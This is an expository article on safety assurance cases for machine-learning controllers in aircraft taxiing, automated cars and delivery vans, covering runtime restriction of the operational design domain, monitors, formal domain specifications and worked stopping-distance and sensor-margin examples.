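# Assurance cases for machine-learning controllers that restrict their own operating domain

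## Background: learned controllers, operating domains and safety arguments

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators in transport and medical devices often require one before a product enters service. Making this argument is harder when part of a control system learned its task from data, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. One answer is to run such a system only in conditions that engineers have assessed, and to let it withdraw from some of those conditions during operation, when the weather worsens or a sensor fails. The safety argument then has to cover the withdrawal as well as the driving or taxiing.

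### An aircraft on a runway and a car in fog

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a set-up in which the network estimates the aircraft's position from images taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller converts the estimate into the equivalent of a steering angle. The two most important quantities are cross-track error, the horizontal distance between the centreline and the aircraft's long axis, and heading error, the angle between the centreline and that axis.

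*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) works through one operating context for an aircraft of this kind, in which it taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, with low visibility and no crosswind. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. A controller fault that steers the aircraft off the centreline could cause this, but so could centreline markings that the camera cannot detect, even if the steering law has no faults.

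Fog can lead automated cars to restrict their own operation. At around six in the morning on 11 April 2023, several of Waymo's cars met dense fog in San Francisco and pulled over, impeding some traffic until the fog began to clear, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog*. Waymo said it had planned software updates to improve its cars' performance in fog and when parking. Jalopnik's *Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog* (2023) says the interruption lasted minutes. The cars did roughly what a cautious designer would want and still got in other people's way, so a designer has to consider whether a car is too ready to stop as well as whether it is too slow to do so.

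### What makes a controller "learned"

A learned controller is a control system in which at least one part that affects the commands, often perception, was trained on data. The TaxiNet aircraft has a learned controller, although a person wrote its steering law, because an error in the learned position estimate produces a wrong steering angle even when the law is sound.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" from "learning" systems. Developers train a learned system offline and then freeze it, so they can assess it before it enters service. They must assess each later version again. A learning system keeps changing in operation, so nobody can qualify every version, and the safety argument would have to address the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic. EASA, the European Union's aviation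 safety agency, likewise limits its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that are frozen at the time of approval. A frozen controller can still restrict its operating domain, because this changes only the conditions in which the network may influence the steering, not the network's weights.

A neural network is still hard to interpret after it has been frozen. In conventional aviation software, engineers derive each detailed requirement from a broader one and trace it down to the code, so a reviewer can check which lines implement which requirement. The TaxiNet network in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers, including five convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. A reviewer can inspect the numbers and arithmetic in these layers, but no particular weight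 implements a requirement such as "do not mistake a tar seam for the centreline". The FAA concludes that requirements can no longer be traced at this point, and that the usual analysis of failure modes also suffers, because engineers may be unable to identify the network's anomalous behaviour in advance.

Assurance of a learned component therefore depends mostly on data and tests. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the component, with further tests of the surrounding system and aircraft. EASA proposes "learning assurance", which involves checking that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model performs adequately on unseen data. Both approaches require someone to specify first which conditions the data and tests should represent.

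### The operating domain, and what it means to restrict it

The operating domain, or operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions in which engineers designed the system to work, such as weather, place, speed and lighting. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats it as a subset of a larger set, the operational domain, and specifies it as a collection of statements about attributes. For a car, such statements might be "visibility is at least 100 metres" and "speed is at most 50 km/h". The terms vary across industries. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system should function, and "operational design domain" for a finer description that applies to the machine-learning part. EASA also notes that the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so a domain need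 not have a fixed minimum and maximum for each parameter. For example, a car's domain might include moderate fog at 30 km/h but not at 80 km/h.

Engineers traditionally fixed the operating domain once, as a description of where the product could go. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recounts how recent research has made it an input to monitoring and fallback decisions during operation. The restricted domain is the part of the operating domain in which the system may operate now, given what it senses and which of its components work. Colwell and colleagues proposed the idea as the "restricted operational domain", according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). If D is the operating domain and R(t) is the restricted domain at time t, then R(t) is always a subset of D, and the learned controller may stay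 in control only while the actual conditions lie inside R(t). For example, a car that loses a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might still be allowed to drive in clear daylight but not at night or in fog. Restriction can remove conditions from D and later restore them, but it cannot add a condition that nobody assessed.

Any such scheme needs a limit, a monitor and a response. The limit is a boundary on some quantity, such as visibility. The monitor checks during operation whether conditions are within the limit, and the response is what the vehicle does when they are not. The vehicle can enforce the limit only if it has both a monitor and a response.

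Fog suits this treatment well because it can be measured. Meteorological Technology International's *Waymo develops localized fog maps to improve autonomous vehicle performance* describes how Waymo combined weather data from its cars' sensors with readings from visibility sensors on the ground to measure visibility around the vehicle in real time. An engineer can then set a threshold for visibility. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that an automated vehicle needs two options, adapting its driving to the capabilities it has left and switching to a separate fallback, so the response need not be a stop. The limit and the response also constrain each other, because a visibility limit does little good if the car crosses it with too little clear road left to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal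 Risk Maneuver Capability* defines the domain by whether the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the move that brings it to a safe state.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a group within Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives the definitions that most safety engineers would recognise. It defines an argument as a connected series of claims meant to establish an overall claim, and a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Claims rest on further claims, and the lowest ones rest on evidence such as test reports, analyses and service records. The reasoning is generally inductive, so unlike a mathematical proof, an assurance case makes its top claim probable rather than certain, even when the evidence is good. An assurance case also differs from a certificate that the developer followed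 a prescribed process, because its author has to explain why each piece of evidence bears on safety. That author is a person or a company, and the FAA insists that the system's designer, not the AI, is responsible for assurance.

Gaps are hard to see in a long argument written as prose. In the early 1990s, the ASAM-II project at the University of York produced a graphical alternative, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at York provided a method for building the diagrams from the top down, and a community of users agreed on the first version of the GSN standard in 2011.

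A small case about the taxiing aircraft needs only four elements. The rectangle at the top contains a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim, "The aircraft stays on the runway while taxiing by camera." A box with rounded sides beside it gives the context, which is daylight, no crosswind and a speed of at most 25 knots. A second rectangle below the first contains another goal, "True cross-track error stays under 2 metres from start to stop." A circle at the bottom refers to the evidence, a report on a set of recorded taxi runs. A line with a hollow arrowhead runs from the top goal to its context. Lines with solid arrowheads, which mean "supported by", run from the top goal to the lower one and from the lower goal to the circle. Larger diagrams also use parallelograms to explain how a goal follows from the goals beneath it.

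Drawing the case this way lets a reviewer challenge each inference separately. The upper solid arrow represents the claim that 2 metres is close enough for this aircraft on this width of pavement. The lower one represents the claim that the recorded runs are representative of the whole context. Suppose every run took place on a dry runway. Because the context does not exclude rain, the reviewer has found a defeater, a specific doubt that would undermine the argument if true. The engineer can run more tests or add "dry runway" to the context. Adding the restriction is easier, but something on board then has to detect when the runway is wet. SCSC states that its notation only documents an argument and does not establish that the argument is true.

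### Claims that an observation could refute

"The system detects fog reliably" is too vague to work well as a claim. If the car drives into a fog bank at full speed, the manufacturer can still reply that the fog was thin, that the car eventually detected it, or that one miss doesn't make the system unreliable. SCSC lists similarly vague words, including "timely", "effective", "normal" and "appropriate", and asks authors who use one to define it precisely, in verifiable terms.

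A falsifiable claim is precise enough that a specific observation would show it to be false. Here is one for the car, with invented numbers: "On dry roads, by day and by night, at speeds up to 50 km/h, the car begins to brake within 2 seconds of visibility falling below 100 metres, in at least 990 of 1,000 test encounters with fog." The claim includes a visibility threshold, a time limit, a success rate and test conditions, so 11 late or missing responses in the 1,000 encounters would refute it.

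A critic can also use precise numbers to check whether the claim is useful. A car at speed v that reacts after time t and then brakes at a constant rate a stops in a distance of vt + v²/2a. At 50 km/h, with 2 seconds to react and moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 60 metres, which fits inside the 100 metres of visible road. At 100 km/h it needs about 184 metres, so a version of the claim for motorways could pass every test and still permit a collision with a stationary lorry.

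In July 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, wrote to Tesla about Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to stay attentive. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. It requests detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, with parameters such as fog density where Tesla has them. It also asks which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise at all, which may be the hardest question to answer from the system's own records.

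*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) gives a precise claim for the aircraft, |CTEₐ| < 2 m, where CTEₐ is the actual cross-track error. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was tighter, at 1.5 metres. A precise claim can still be too narrow to be useful, and SCSC gives the example of an argument that shows a system is safe on Tuesdays. According to *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), taxiing has to work at night, in rain, in low visibility and under crosswinds. A claim limited to calm, clear noons would leave most of the required conditions uncovered.

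### Why the system's own judgement is the weak point

The claim is about CTEₐ, the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, which engineers can measure separately during a test. In service the controller may have only the network's estimate, so a system whose competence is in doubt would help judge where it is competent. If the aircraft is 3 metres off the centreline and the network estimates half a metre, a monitor that compares the estimate with the 2-metre limit raises no alarm.

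Fog raises the same difficulty, since it can spoil both the images and any check that relies on them. Suppose that in fog the perception is wrong in 1 case out of 100, and the monitor misses 1 in every 100 wrong outputs. If the monitor's misses are independent of the perception errors, a wrong output gets through in 1 case out of 10,000. If droplets on a shared lens cause both to fail, the rate can be as high as 1 in 100, the same as with no monitor.

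NHTSA's Tesla investigation suggests that this is a practical worry. When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. By Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles. The crashes are good evidence that a degraded camera system can fail to detect its own degradation, but they give no failure rate without a count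 of successful detections, and an open investigation is not a finding of defect.

The traditional remedy is to keep the monitor separate, simple enough to verify and forbidden to use the learned component's outputs. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) accept the reason for this ban, that learned components have rare faults that testing tends to miss, but object that simple monitors perform poorly and limit the performance of the whole system. Their design lets the monitor use the learned outputs under formally derived conditions, so that safety does not depend on those outputs being right. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* starts from a more pessimistic assumption. It models the TaxiNet controller and the aircraft's motion but lets the network's estimates take any value, whatever the true position. With either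 approach, the assurance case needs a separate claim about the monitor, supported by evidence from the fog, glare and faded paint in which the cameras perform badly.

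## How a system narrows its own operating domain while running

A monitor that perfectly enforces an out-of-date limit can still permit dangerous driving. For example, a car might be able to detect a stalled lorry 75 metres ahead when it sets off, but only 60 metres ahead once dirt covers part of a sensor. A top speed calculated for 75 metres would then be too high. The system therefore has to recalculate its restricted domain during the trip and compare the result with current driving conditions.

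### One pass through the loop

The system repeatedly recalculates its operating domain while the vehicle operates. Each time, it measures outside conditions, such as visibility, light and road surface, and the health of its own components. It works out which part of the domain those components can still support, then checks whether current conditions, including the vehicle's speed, fall within that part. It then chooses a response and records the event. This requires limits that software can evaluate and monitors that detect a breach.

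A health check needs to test how well a component works as well as whether it is switched on. Czarnecki, in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, lists fly splatters on a lidar and a miscalibrated camera among the ways conditions on the road can differ from those in development. A splattered lidar still sends data, so it would pass a connection test. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* contrasts yes-or-no checks on single components with monitoring that estimates how a weak component affects the whole driving task. One method is a graph that links each capability to those it depends on, with a quality measure at every node. A shorter lidar range would lower the measure for obstacle detection, which would in turn lower the measure for keeping a safe distance.

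The vehicle continues if present conditions lie inside the restricted domain. If they don't, it may be able to return to the domain by slowing down, leaving a larger gap, or taking a route that avoids an unlit road or a steep hill. Otherwise, the system can hand over to a person or a simpler controller, or stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* argues that classifying a vehicle as "operational" or "non-operational" after a fault is too coarse, because the capabilities it needs depend on what it has to do next. A car that must finish its trip still has to cross junctions, whereas one that only has to reach the hard shoulder may need little more than steering, braking and a view of one lane.

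The record is for the engineers. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design that stored breaches of safety requirements and untested situations so that developers could improve their tests and training data. A useful record also includes the restricted domain the system calculated at the time. Without it, an investigator cannot tell whether the car measured the fog wrongly or applied the wrong limit to a correct measurement.

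### The Waterloo concept

The idea of a restricted domain comes from the University of Waterloo in Canada. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, 2018), a master's thesis, proposed that an automated vehicle should carry a representation of its operating domain and modify it to match the vehicle's remaining capabilities. The aim was to keep as much function as possible after a failure and respond in a way that suits the context. Colwell, Phan and colleagues presented the concept at a conference on intelligent vehicles in the same month as the thesis, in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (2018).

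The architecture has a driving layer and a supervising layer. In the supervising layer, health monitors send data about the vehicle's components to a restricted operational domain (ROD) manager, which determines the current restrictions. A ROD monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within them and passes the result to a system supervisor, which selects an operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Czarnecki, who co-supervised the thesis, also includes a system configurator in his diagram of these parts.

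Separating the manager from the monitor helps the safety argument because an assurance case can then make a separate claim about each one's faults, with different evidence for each. If the manager calculates too large a domain, the vehicle can drive into danger even though the monitor makes every comparison correctly. If the monitor fails, the vehicle may leave a correctly calculated domain unnoticed.

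Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept and reported that it brought the university's research vehicle closer to "level 4" automation, where the system handles its own fallback within its operating domain. The work also produced a tool that extracts the architecture of software built on the Robot Operating System, a common robotics framework, and the team used the tool to guide the vehicle's development. The proof of concept is good evidence that the parts can work together, but it does not show how often the restriction would prevent crashes or cause needless stops.

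The concept's main strength is that a vehicle can sometimes continue its trip after a sensor fails. According to *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Colwell and colleagues left the link from the monitoring results back to the driving algorithms for future work, which appears to be the concept's main weakness. Without this link, the planner could start overtaking at a speed that the restricted domain no longer allows, and the supervisor would have to interrupt it. A planner that received the new limit could stay behind the slower vehicle. The separate fallback would still be useful, according to the same paper, because tactical decisions can take seconds and some errors need correction much sooner.

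### Which conditions remain allowed

The restricted domain has a simple formal version. Let c be one full set of conditions in the operating domain D, for example "night, dry road, 50 km/h". Write need(c) for the capabilities that the vehicle requires under c, and have(t) for those available at time t. Then

R(t) = { c in D : need(c) ⊆ have(t) }

A condition stays in the restricted domain only if every capability it requires is currently available. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical car whose lidar has failed.

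| Condition | Capabilities required | Allowed without lidar? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, 50 km/h | Camera, brakes | Yes |
| Clear night, 50 km/h | Camera, lidar, brakes | No |
| Moderate fog, 30 km/h | Radar, lidar, brakes | No |

By definition, losing a capability can only shrink R(t) or leave it unchanged, for any vehicle. The claims about the inputs are harder to establish. Engineers have to show that need(c) lists every sensor that condition c depends on, and that have(t) does not include a component that has already failed.

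A capability such as braking can also weaken without failing. In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues consider a vehicle whose braking distance has grown. Their system looks for new limits under which the impaired vehicle is still safe, such as a lower top speed or a larger minimum distance to other traffic. If it finds none, the vehicle may have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. In slides on the same idea, Mut distinguishes what the system can do safely, which its developer determines, from what it is allowed to do, which a third party controls. In one example, the brakes can supply up to 3 kilonewtons and the operating domain requires at most 2. By that logic, a fault that reduced the maximum to 2.5 would use up some of the reserve without shrinking the domain, while a reduction to 1.5 would force a restriction.

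Mut and colleagues' system has to find its new limits in real time. The alternative is to prepare smaller domains in advance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a proposal by Koopman and colleagues to divide the operating domain into "micro-ODDs". One might cover long stretches at 50 km/h on a dry road, and another might cover icy roads, where the car drives more slowly and carefully. An assessor can examine each domain on a short, prepared list. A search during operation can fit the limits more closely to an unusual fault, but the assurance case has to show that the search never returns an unsafe set of limits and always finishes in time.

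### An illustration with speed, visibility and brakes

The following numbers are illustrative. A car must be able to stop within the distance R over which it can detect an obstacle. Czarnecki calls this requirement "assured clear distance ahead" and notes that both sensor range and road geometry limit the distance, since no sensor looks through the crest of a hill. By the earlier formula for stopping distance (speed v, reaction time t, braking rate a), the requirement is

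v·t + v²/2a ≤ R

and the highest speed that satisfies it is

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aR)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a range of 75 metres allows a speed of 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h. If fog or a dirty sensor reduces the range to 60 metres, the limit falls to about 22.1 metres per second, or 80 km/h. The next table adds a second problem, braking limited to 3 metres per second squared.

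| Detection range | Normal brakes (5 m/s²) | Weak brakes (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 25.0 m/s | 19.8 m/s |
| 60 m | 22.1 m/s | 17.5 m/s |

The system has to calculate the speed limit from all its current capabilities together, as the bottom right cell shows. A designer might instead store separate caps of 22.1 metres per second for reduced visibility and 19.8 for weak brakes, and apply the lower one when both problems occur. But at 19.8 metres per second with weak brakes, the car needs 75 metres to stop, and in reduced visibility it can detect obstacles only 60 metres ahead.

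The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If two identical cars approach each other on a single-track road, each has to stop within half the visible distance. R also has to be a distance at which the system detects obstacles dependably, not just typically. A sample requirement in Czarnecki's slides is that a system detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most 0.5 seconds and at most a one-in-a-billion probability of missing them. Without such a probability, a range is little help in judging whether 22 metres per second is safe.

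### When the vehicle is already outside the new limits

Changing R(t) does not change the vehicle's speed. Suppose the illustrative car is travelling at 25 metres per second when its detection range drops suddenly from 75 to 60 metres. The software correctly lowers the restricted domain's speed limit to 22.1 metres per second, but the car is still travelling at 25, so it is now in an excursion. If a stalled lorry comes into view at 60 metres at that moment, the car covers 12.5 metres before it reacts and brakes over the remaining 47.5. It hits the lorry at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h.

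Spare braking capacity could prevent this crash. Stopping in time would require braking at about 6.6 metres per second squared, which good tyres can usually provide on a dry road but may not on a wet one. How suddenly the range falls also matters. If fog thickens so that the car loses 1 metre of range each second, it has to brake at only about 0.2 metres per second squared to stay within the limit, which passengers would hardly notice. A sensor that fails outright removes the whole distance at once. Gradual changes therefore allow early action, and *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* describes monitoring that detects an approaching limit and reduces the vehicle's functions before normal operation becomes unsafe. For sudden failures, the assurance case needs a reserve that is already in place.

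Slowing down does not always return a vehicle to its restricted domain. In the earlier table, the car that loses its lidar at night is outside that domain at every speed listed, so it needs a way to stop that works without the lidar. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a harder case, in which an automated car reaches a construction site outside its operating domain and a remote operator drives it through. If the radio connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer steer, and the automated system is in conditions it was not designed for, where it may be unable to carry out even its own emergency manoeuvre.

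Stopping has its own risks, so a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than is acceptable. The same paper describes a simulation in which a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this response could count as unsafe under their assumptions.

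This is why they end the operating domain where a minimal risk manoeuvre is no longer possible, and why they use a dedicated system to perform it. In the Waterloo concept, the subsystems that still work determine where the vehicle can continue its mission. The two tests combine well. Together, they keep a condition in the restricted domain only if the vehicle can drive in it now and could also stop safely in it after the next plausible failure. The stopping requirement reduces availability somewhat, since it excludes stretches of road where the vehicle can drive well but has nowhere to stop.

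### Onboard monitoring with a remote operator

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany developed the "connected dependability cage" for VanAssist, a parcel-delivery project that ran from 2018 to 2021. An onboard monitor supervises each van and can stop it, while a human operator in a remote control centre watches live sensor data and decides how the van may proceed.

The monitor in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) triggers an emergency stop if either of two checks fails. The first check counts the lidar points inside a safe zone around the van, where too many points indicate an obstacle. The monitor calculates this zone from speed and steering angle, so the zone lengthens as the van goes faster. The second check measures the sharpness of the camera images and treats a blurred image as invalid. The paper presents this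 check as a constraint on the operating domain because darkness, like fallen leaves, can blur the image.

The van has five driving modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote driving, driving by a person on board, and emergency stop. If a rubbish bin narrows the road, the van stops, and the operator looks at the images and may select limited autonomy, in which the van drives more slowly with a smaller safe zone. The lower speed shortens the braking distance, which justifies some of the reduction in the zone. However, Aniculaesei and colleagues describe the safety criteria as weaker in this mode and therefore make the operator share responsibility.

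Software for switching between modes is small enough to verify exhaustively. Aniculaesei and colleagues built it as a state machine, a program with a fixed set of modes and rules for moving between them. A model checker can search all its reachable states for one that breaks a stated safety property. The researchers state that their result, that the van stays safe throughout a transfer of responsibility, holds only if delays are negligible both on the radio link and between the sensors and the rest of the driving system. At 20 km/h, a van travels 1.1 metres during a 0.2-second delay.

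That distance matters because the margin in the track tests was small. Aniculaesei and colleagues drove a full-size vehicle, PLUTO, towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and tuned the system until it stopped at least 1 metre short. (The 2025 article gives the range in metres per second, probably by mistake, since 20 m/s is 72 km/h.) After they filtered noise from the lidar data, PLUTO completed several laps without an unnecessary emergency stop. They ran the whole delivery scenario only with a one-eighth-scale model car and tested parts of it on the track. The evaluation was qualitative, so it shows that the mechanism works at low speed in a few arranged situations but gives little evidence of how often it would fail on a real delivery round.

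The cage needs less calculation than the Waterloo concept but more human attention. It has no graded map of the conditions a van with a blocked camera could still handle, so it stops the van. Aniculaesei and colleagues leave less critical failures to future research and plan a version in which the van could request limited autonomy and steer around an obstacle without stopping first.

### Restricting the plans of a language-model agent

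A car's restricted domain mostly limits where and how fast it goes, but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language also needs limits on its tasks. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, imagine a care-home robot that uses a large language model to turn instructions into plans. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone during rest periods.

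Their design has three layers. The first compares the plan with the caregiver's intent and the home's rules before the robot observes anything, and the third controls the robot's movements from moment to moment. The second, "operational" layer applies the restriction by estimating the state of the surroundings and blocking every part of the plan outside the operating domain. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so this layer removes the planned visit there. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but still inside the domain, so the robot may use it below a set speed.

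Within the valid domain, the layer also sets an "autonomy envelope", which specifies the robot's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may act before a checkpoint. When conditions worsen, the layer may only make changes that increase caution, such as removing a tool or calling for a person. It also returns a yes or no on whether the robot is inside its domain, which makes the decision easier to audit.

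Removing one step can undermine the remaining steps. If the robot was supposed to collect water in Room 15 and that step is removed, it would still go to Room 18, but without the water. The design handles such problems by sending reports up to the first layer, which can then revise the plan. In the paper's example, rearranged furniture in Room 18 triggers a report with an updated map of obstacles.

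Bensalem and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the care home is an illustration, not an experiment. They concede that a layer cautious enough to block every action would still satisfy the safety guarantee. They also limit the proposal to agents that plan further ahead than the checks take to run, so the full sequence can't be used for a car's emergency braking. The definite verdict also depends on an estimate of the surroundings, so if the robot mistakes a closed room for an open one, the layer will approve the visit without indicating any uncertainty.

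### When the limits may widen again

A system that narrows its domain also needs to widen it again when conditions improve, such as when fog lifts or a technician cleans a lens, or it would eventually stop operating. Widening deserves more caution than narrowing, because a car that lifts a restriction too soon may be travelling too fast to stop, while a needless restriction only delays it, provided it slows down smoothly.

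Of the systems described here, the cage has the strictest rule for restoring autonomy. The van never returns from an emergency stop to full autonomy by itself. When leaves cover the camera, someone nearby has to remove them and tell the remote operator, who confirms from the live images that the problem has gone and selects the new mode. In the laboratory test, Aniculaesei and colleagues also required the safe zone to be free of obstacles. The operator must also confirm a change from limited to full autonomy. This rule suits a delivery van that stops occasionally. A fleet of cars in changeable weather would need many operators to approve a wider domain each time visibility improved, so automatic widening becomes attractive there.

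Automatic widening can cause oscillation. The illustrative car has a limit of 25 metres per second when the range is at least 75 metres and 22.1 when it is between 60 and 75. If the measured range fluctuates between 73 and 77 metres, a single threshold makes the car brake and accelerate repeatedly, which annoys passengers and could surprise the driver behind. Engineers usually prevent this with hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for narrowing and widening. The car could slow down as soon as the range falls below 75 metres but regain the higher limit only after the range has stayed above 85 metres for 30 seconds. Small fluctuations around 75 metres would then cause only one change of mode.

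In this example, waiting thirty extra seconds at 22.1 metres per second delays the car by less than four seconds, or about 86 metres. Repeated readings help if their errors are independent, but if the errors share a cause, such as droplets on a shared lens, a third reading or a longer wait adds almost nothing to the first reading.

A car on an empty road has no obstacles to detect, so it needs other evidence that it could detect a distant one, such as picking out a mapped road sign at 85 metres. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* mentions a proposal by Koopman and colleagues for occasional "self-characterization" manoeuvres, in which a vehicle checks its remaining capabilities. An example would be a gentle brake test with no one behind, although this measures only gentle braking and does not show that the car could make an emergency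 stop.

The rule for lifting a restriction should also depend on what caused it. Weather often improves on its own, so a delay and a second threshold may be enough. But a loose connector can work during each check and fail again a minute later. If a lidar has dropped out three times in ten minutes, a sensible design keeps the restriction in place until a technician inspects the sensor, even if its latest readings look normal.

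## Writing the limits so that a computer can check them

A company might describe its car's operating domain as "motorways in good weather". A human driver can act on that description, but software can't, because it doesn't state which quantities to measure or which values count as good. Engineers might also interpret it differently, with one allowing drizzle at any speed and another only below 80 km/h.

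The automotive industry's usual definition of the operating domain, from the engineering society SAE International, has a similar weakness. It refers to "operating conditions" and "restrictions", but according to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, it defines neither term clearly, so different teams can base their work on different interpretations.

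### From words to variables

An engineer can make "good weather" checkable by replacing it with measurable variables and a permitted range for each, such as visibility of at least 200 metres and rainfall below 2 millimetres an hour. Ranges alone are rarely enough, because the limit on one variable may depend on another. In the stopping-distance example, the top speed depended on the detection range. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the list of variables and ranges the taxonomy and the dependencies between them the ontology. They consider the dependencies much harder to write down in advance, especially those involving weather.

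The formalization paper starts with attributes A₁ to Aₙ, each of which has a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of these values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The operating domain contains the combinations that satisfy a specification:

ODD = { x in OD : Spec(x) is true }

Spec consists of statements that each compare one attribute with a fixed value, joined by "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). The paper's example is a vehicle that may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h:

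(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

To monitor the domain, the vehicle measures each attribute and evaluates this formula. Even here the translation changed the meaning slightly, since "up to 60 km/h" seems to include exactly 60 and the formula excludes it.

The paper leaves conditional statements to future work, although simple ones can be written with "and" and "not". For example, "No faster than 30 km/h when visibility is below 100 metres" becomes ¬(visibility < 100 m ∧ speed > 30 km/h). The stopping-distance rule is harder because it compares speed with detection range, and each statement can compare only one attribute with a constant. An engineer could approximate the rule with a separate condition for each band of detection range, but the car's speed limit would then be slightly lower than necessary within each band.

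A specification also needs a rule for attributes it doesn't mention. The paper uses a "permissive assumption", which allows every value of an unmentioned attribute. If the specification has no statement about road surface, the car may drive on ice. The opposite default would be safer but impractical, since no list covers every attribute of a road and almost any trip would be forbidden. The assurance case therefore has to justify the list of attributes as well as the limits on them.

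### A margin for sensor error

The specification concerns true values, but the car has only readings. Suppose a car may drive only while visibility is at least 200 metres, and tests have shown that its visibility sensor reads at most 10% too high or too low. If the true visibility is V, the reading r lies between 0.9V and 1.1V. The dangerous error is a reading that is too high, so the car has to assume that V is only r/1.1. That is at least 200 metres when

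r ≥ 1.1 × 200 = 220 metres

so the car must act as soon as the reading falls below 220 metres.

Fog can also thicken while the car responds. If visibility can fall by 2 metres per second, and the car needs 10 seconds after the measurement to complete its response, the true visibility has to be at least 220 metres when measured. The threshold for the reading then rises to 1.1 × 220 = 242 metres. For an upper limit, the threshold has to be below the limit. A car with a 50 km/h limit and a speed error of up to 2 km/h has to act at a reading of 48 km/h.

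A threshold of 242 metres will sometimes restrict the car needlessly. At a true visibility of 260 metres, for example, the sensor may read 234, and the car will slow down although the fog is no threat. This can happen at any true visibility up to about 269 metres. A better sensor would narrow this range, and may be a cheaper way to prevent needless slowdowns than any change to the driving software.

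The 10% figure also needs evidence from real fog. If the error reaches 25% in dense fog, a reading of 242 metres can mean a true visibility of 194 metres, which is below the limit even before accounting for any delay.

### Passing the domain down to the learned component

A limit for a whole vehicle may not suit the neural network inside it. Aviation engineers divide requirements among systems, subsystems and components, and *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) divides the operating domain in the same way. The aircraft's domain passes to a subsystem, then to a "machine-learning constituent", and finally to the model. The constituent contains one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. At each level the parameters can describe the environment,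 the aircraft's state, or the health of its parts, so the domain can include conditions such as rain or a failed actuator.

The example is a function used during takeoff. The table gives the function's limits on altitude and Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound.

| Level | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Constituent, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
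| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

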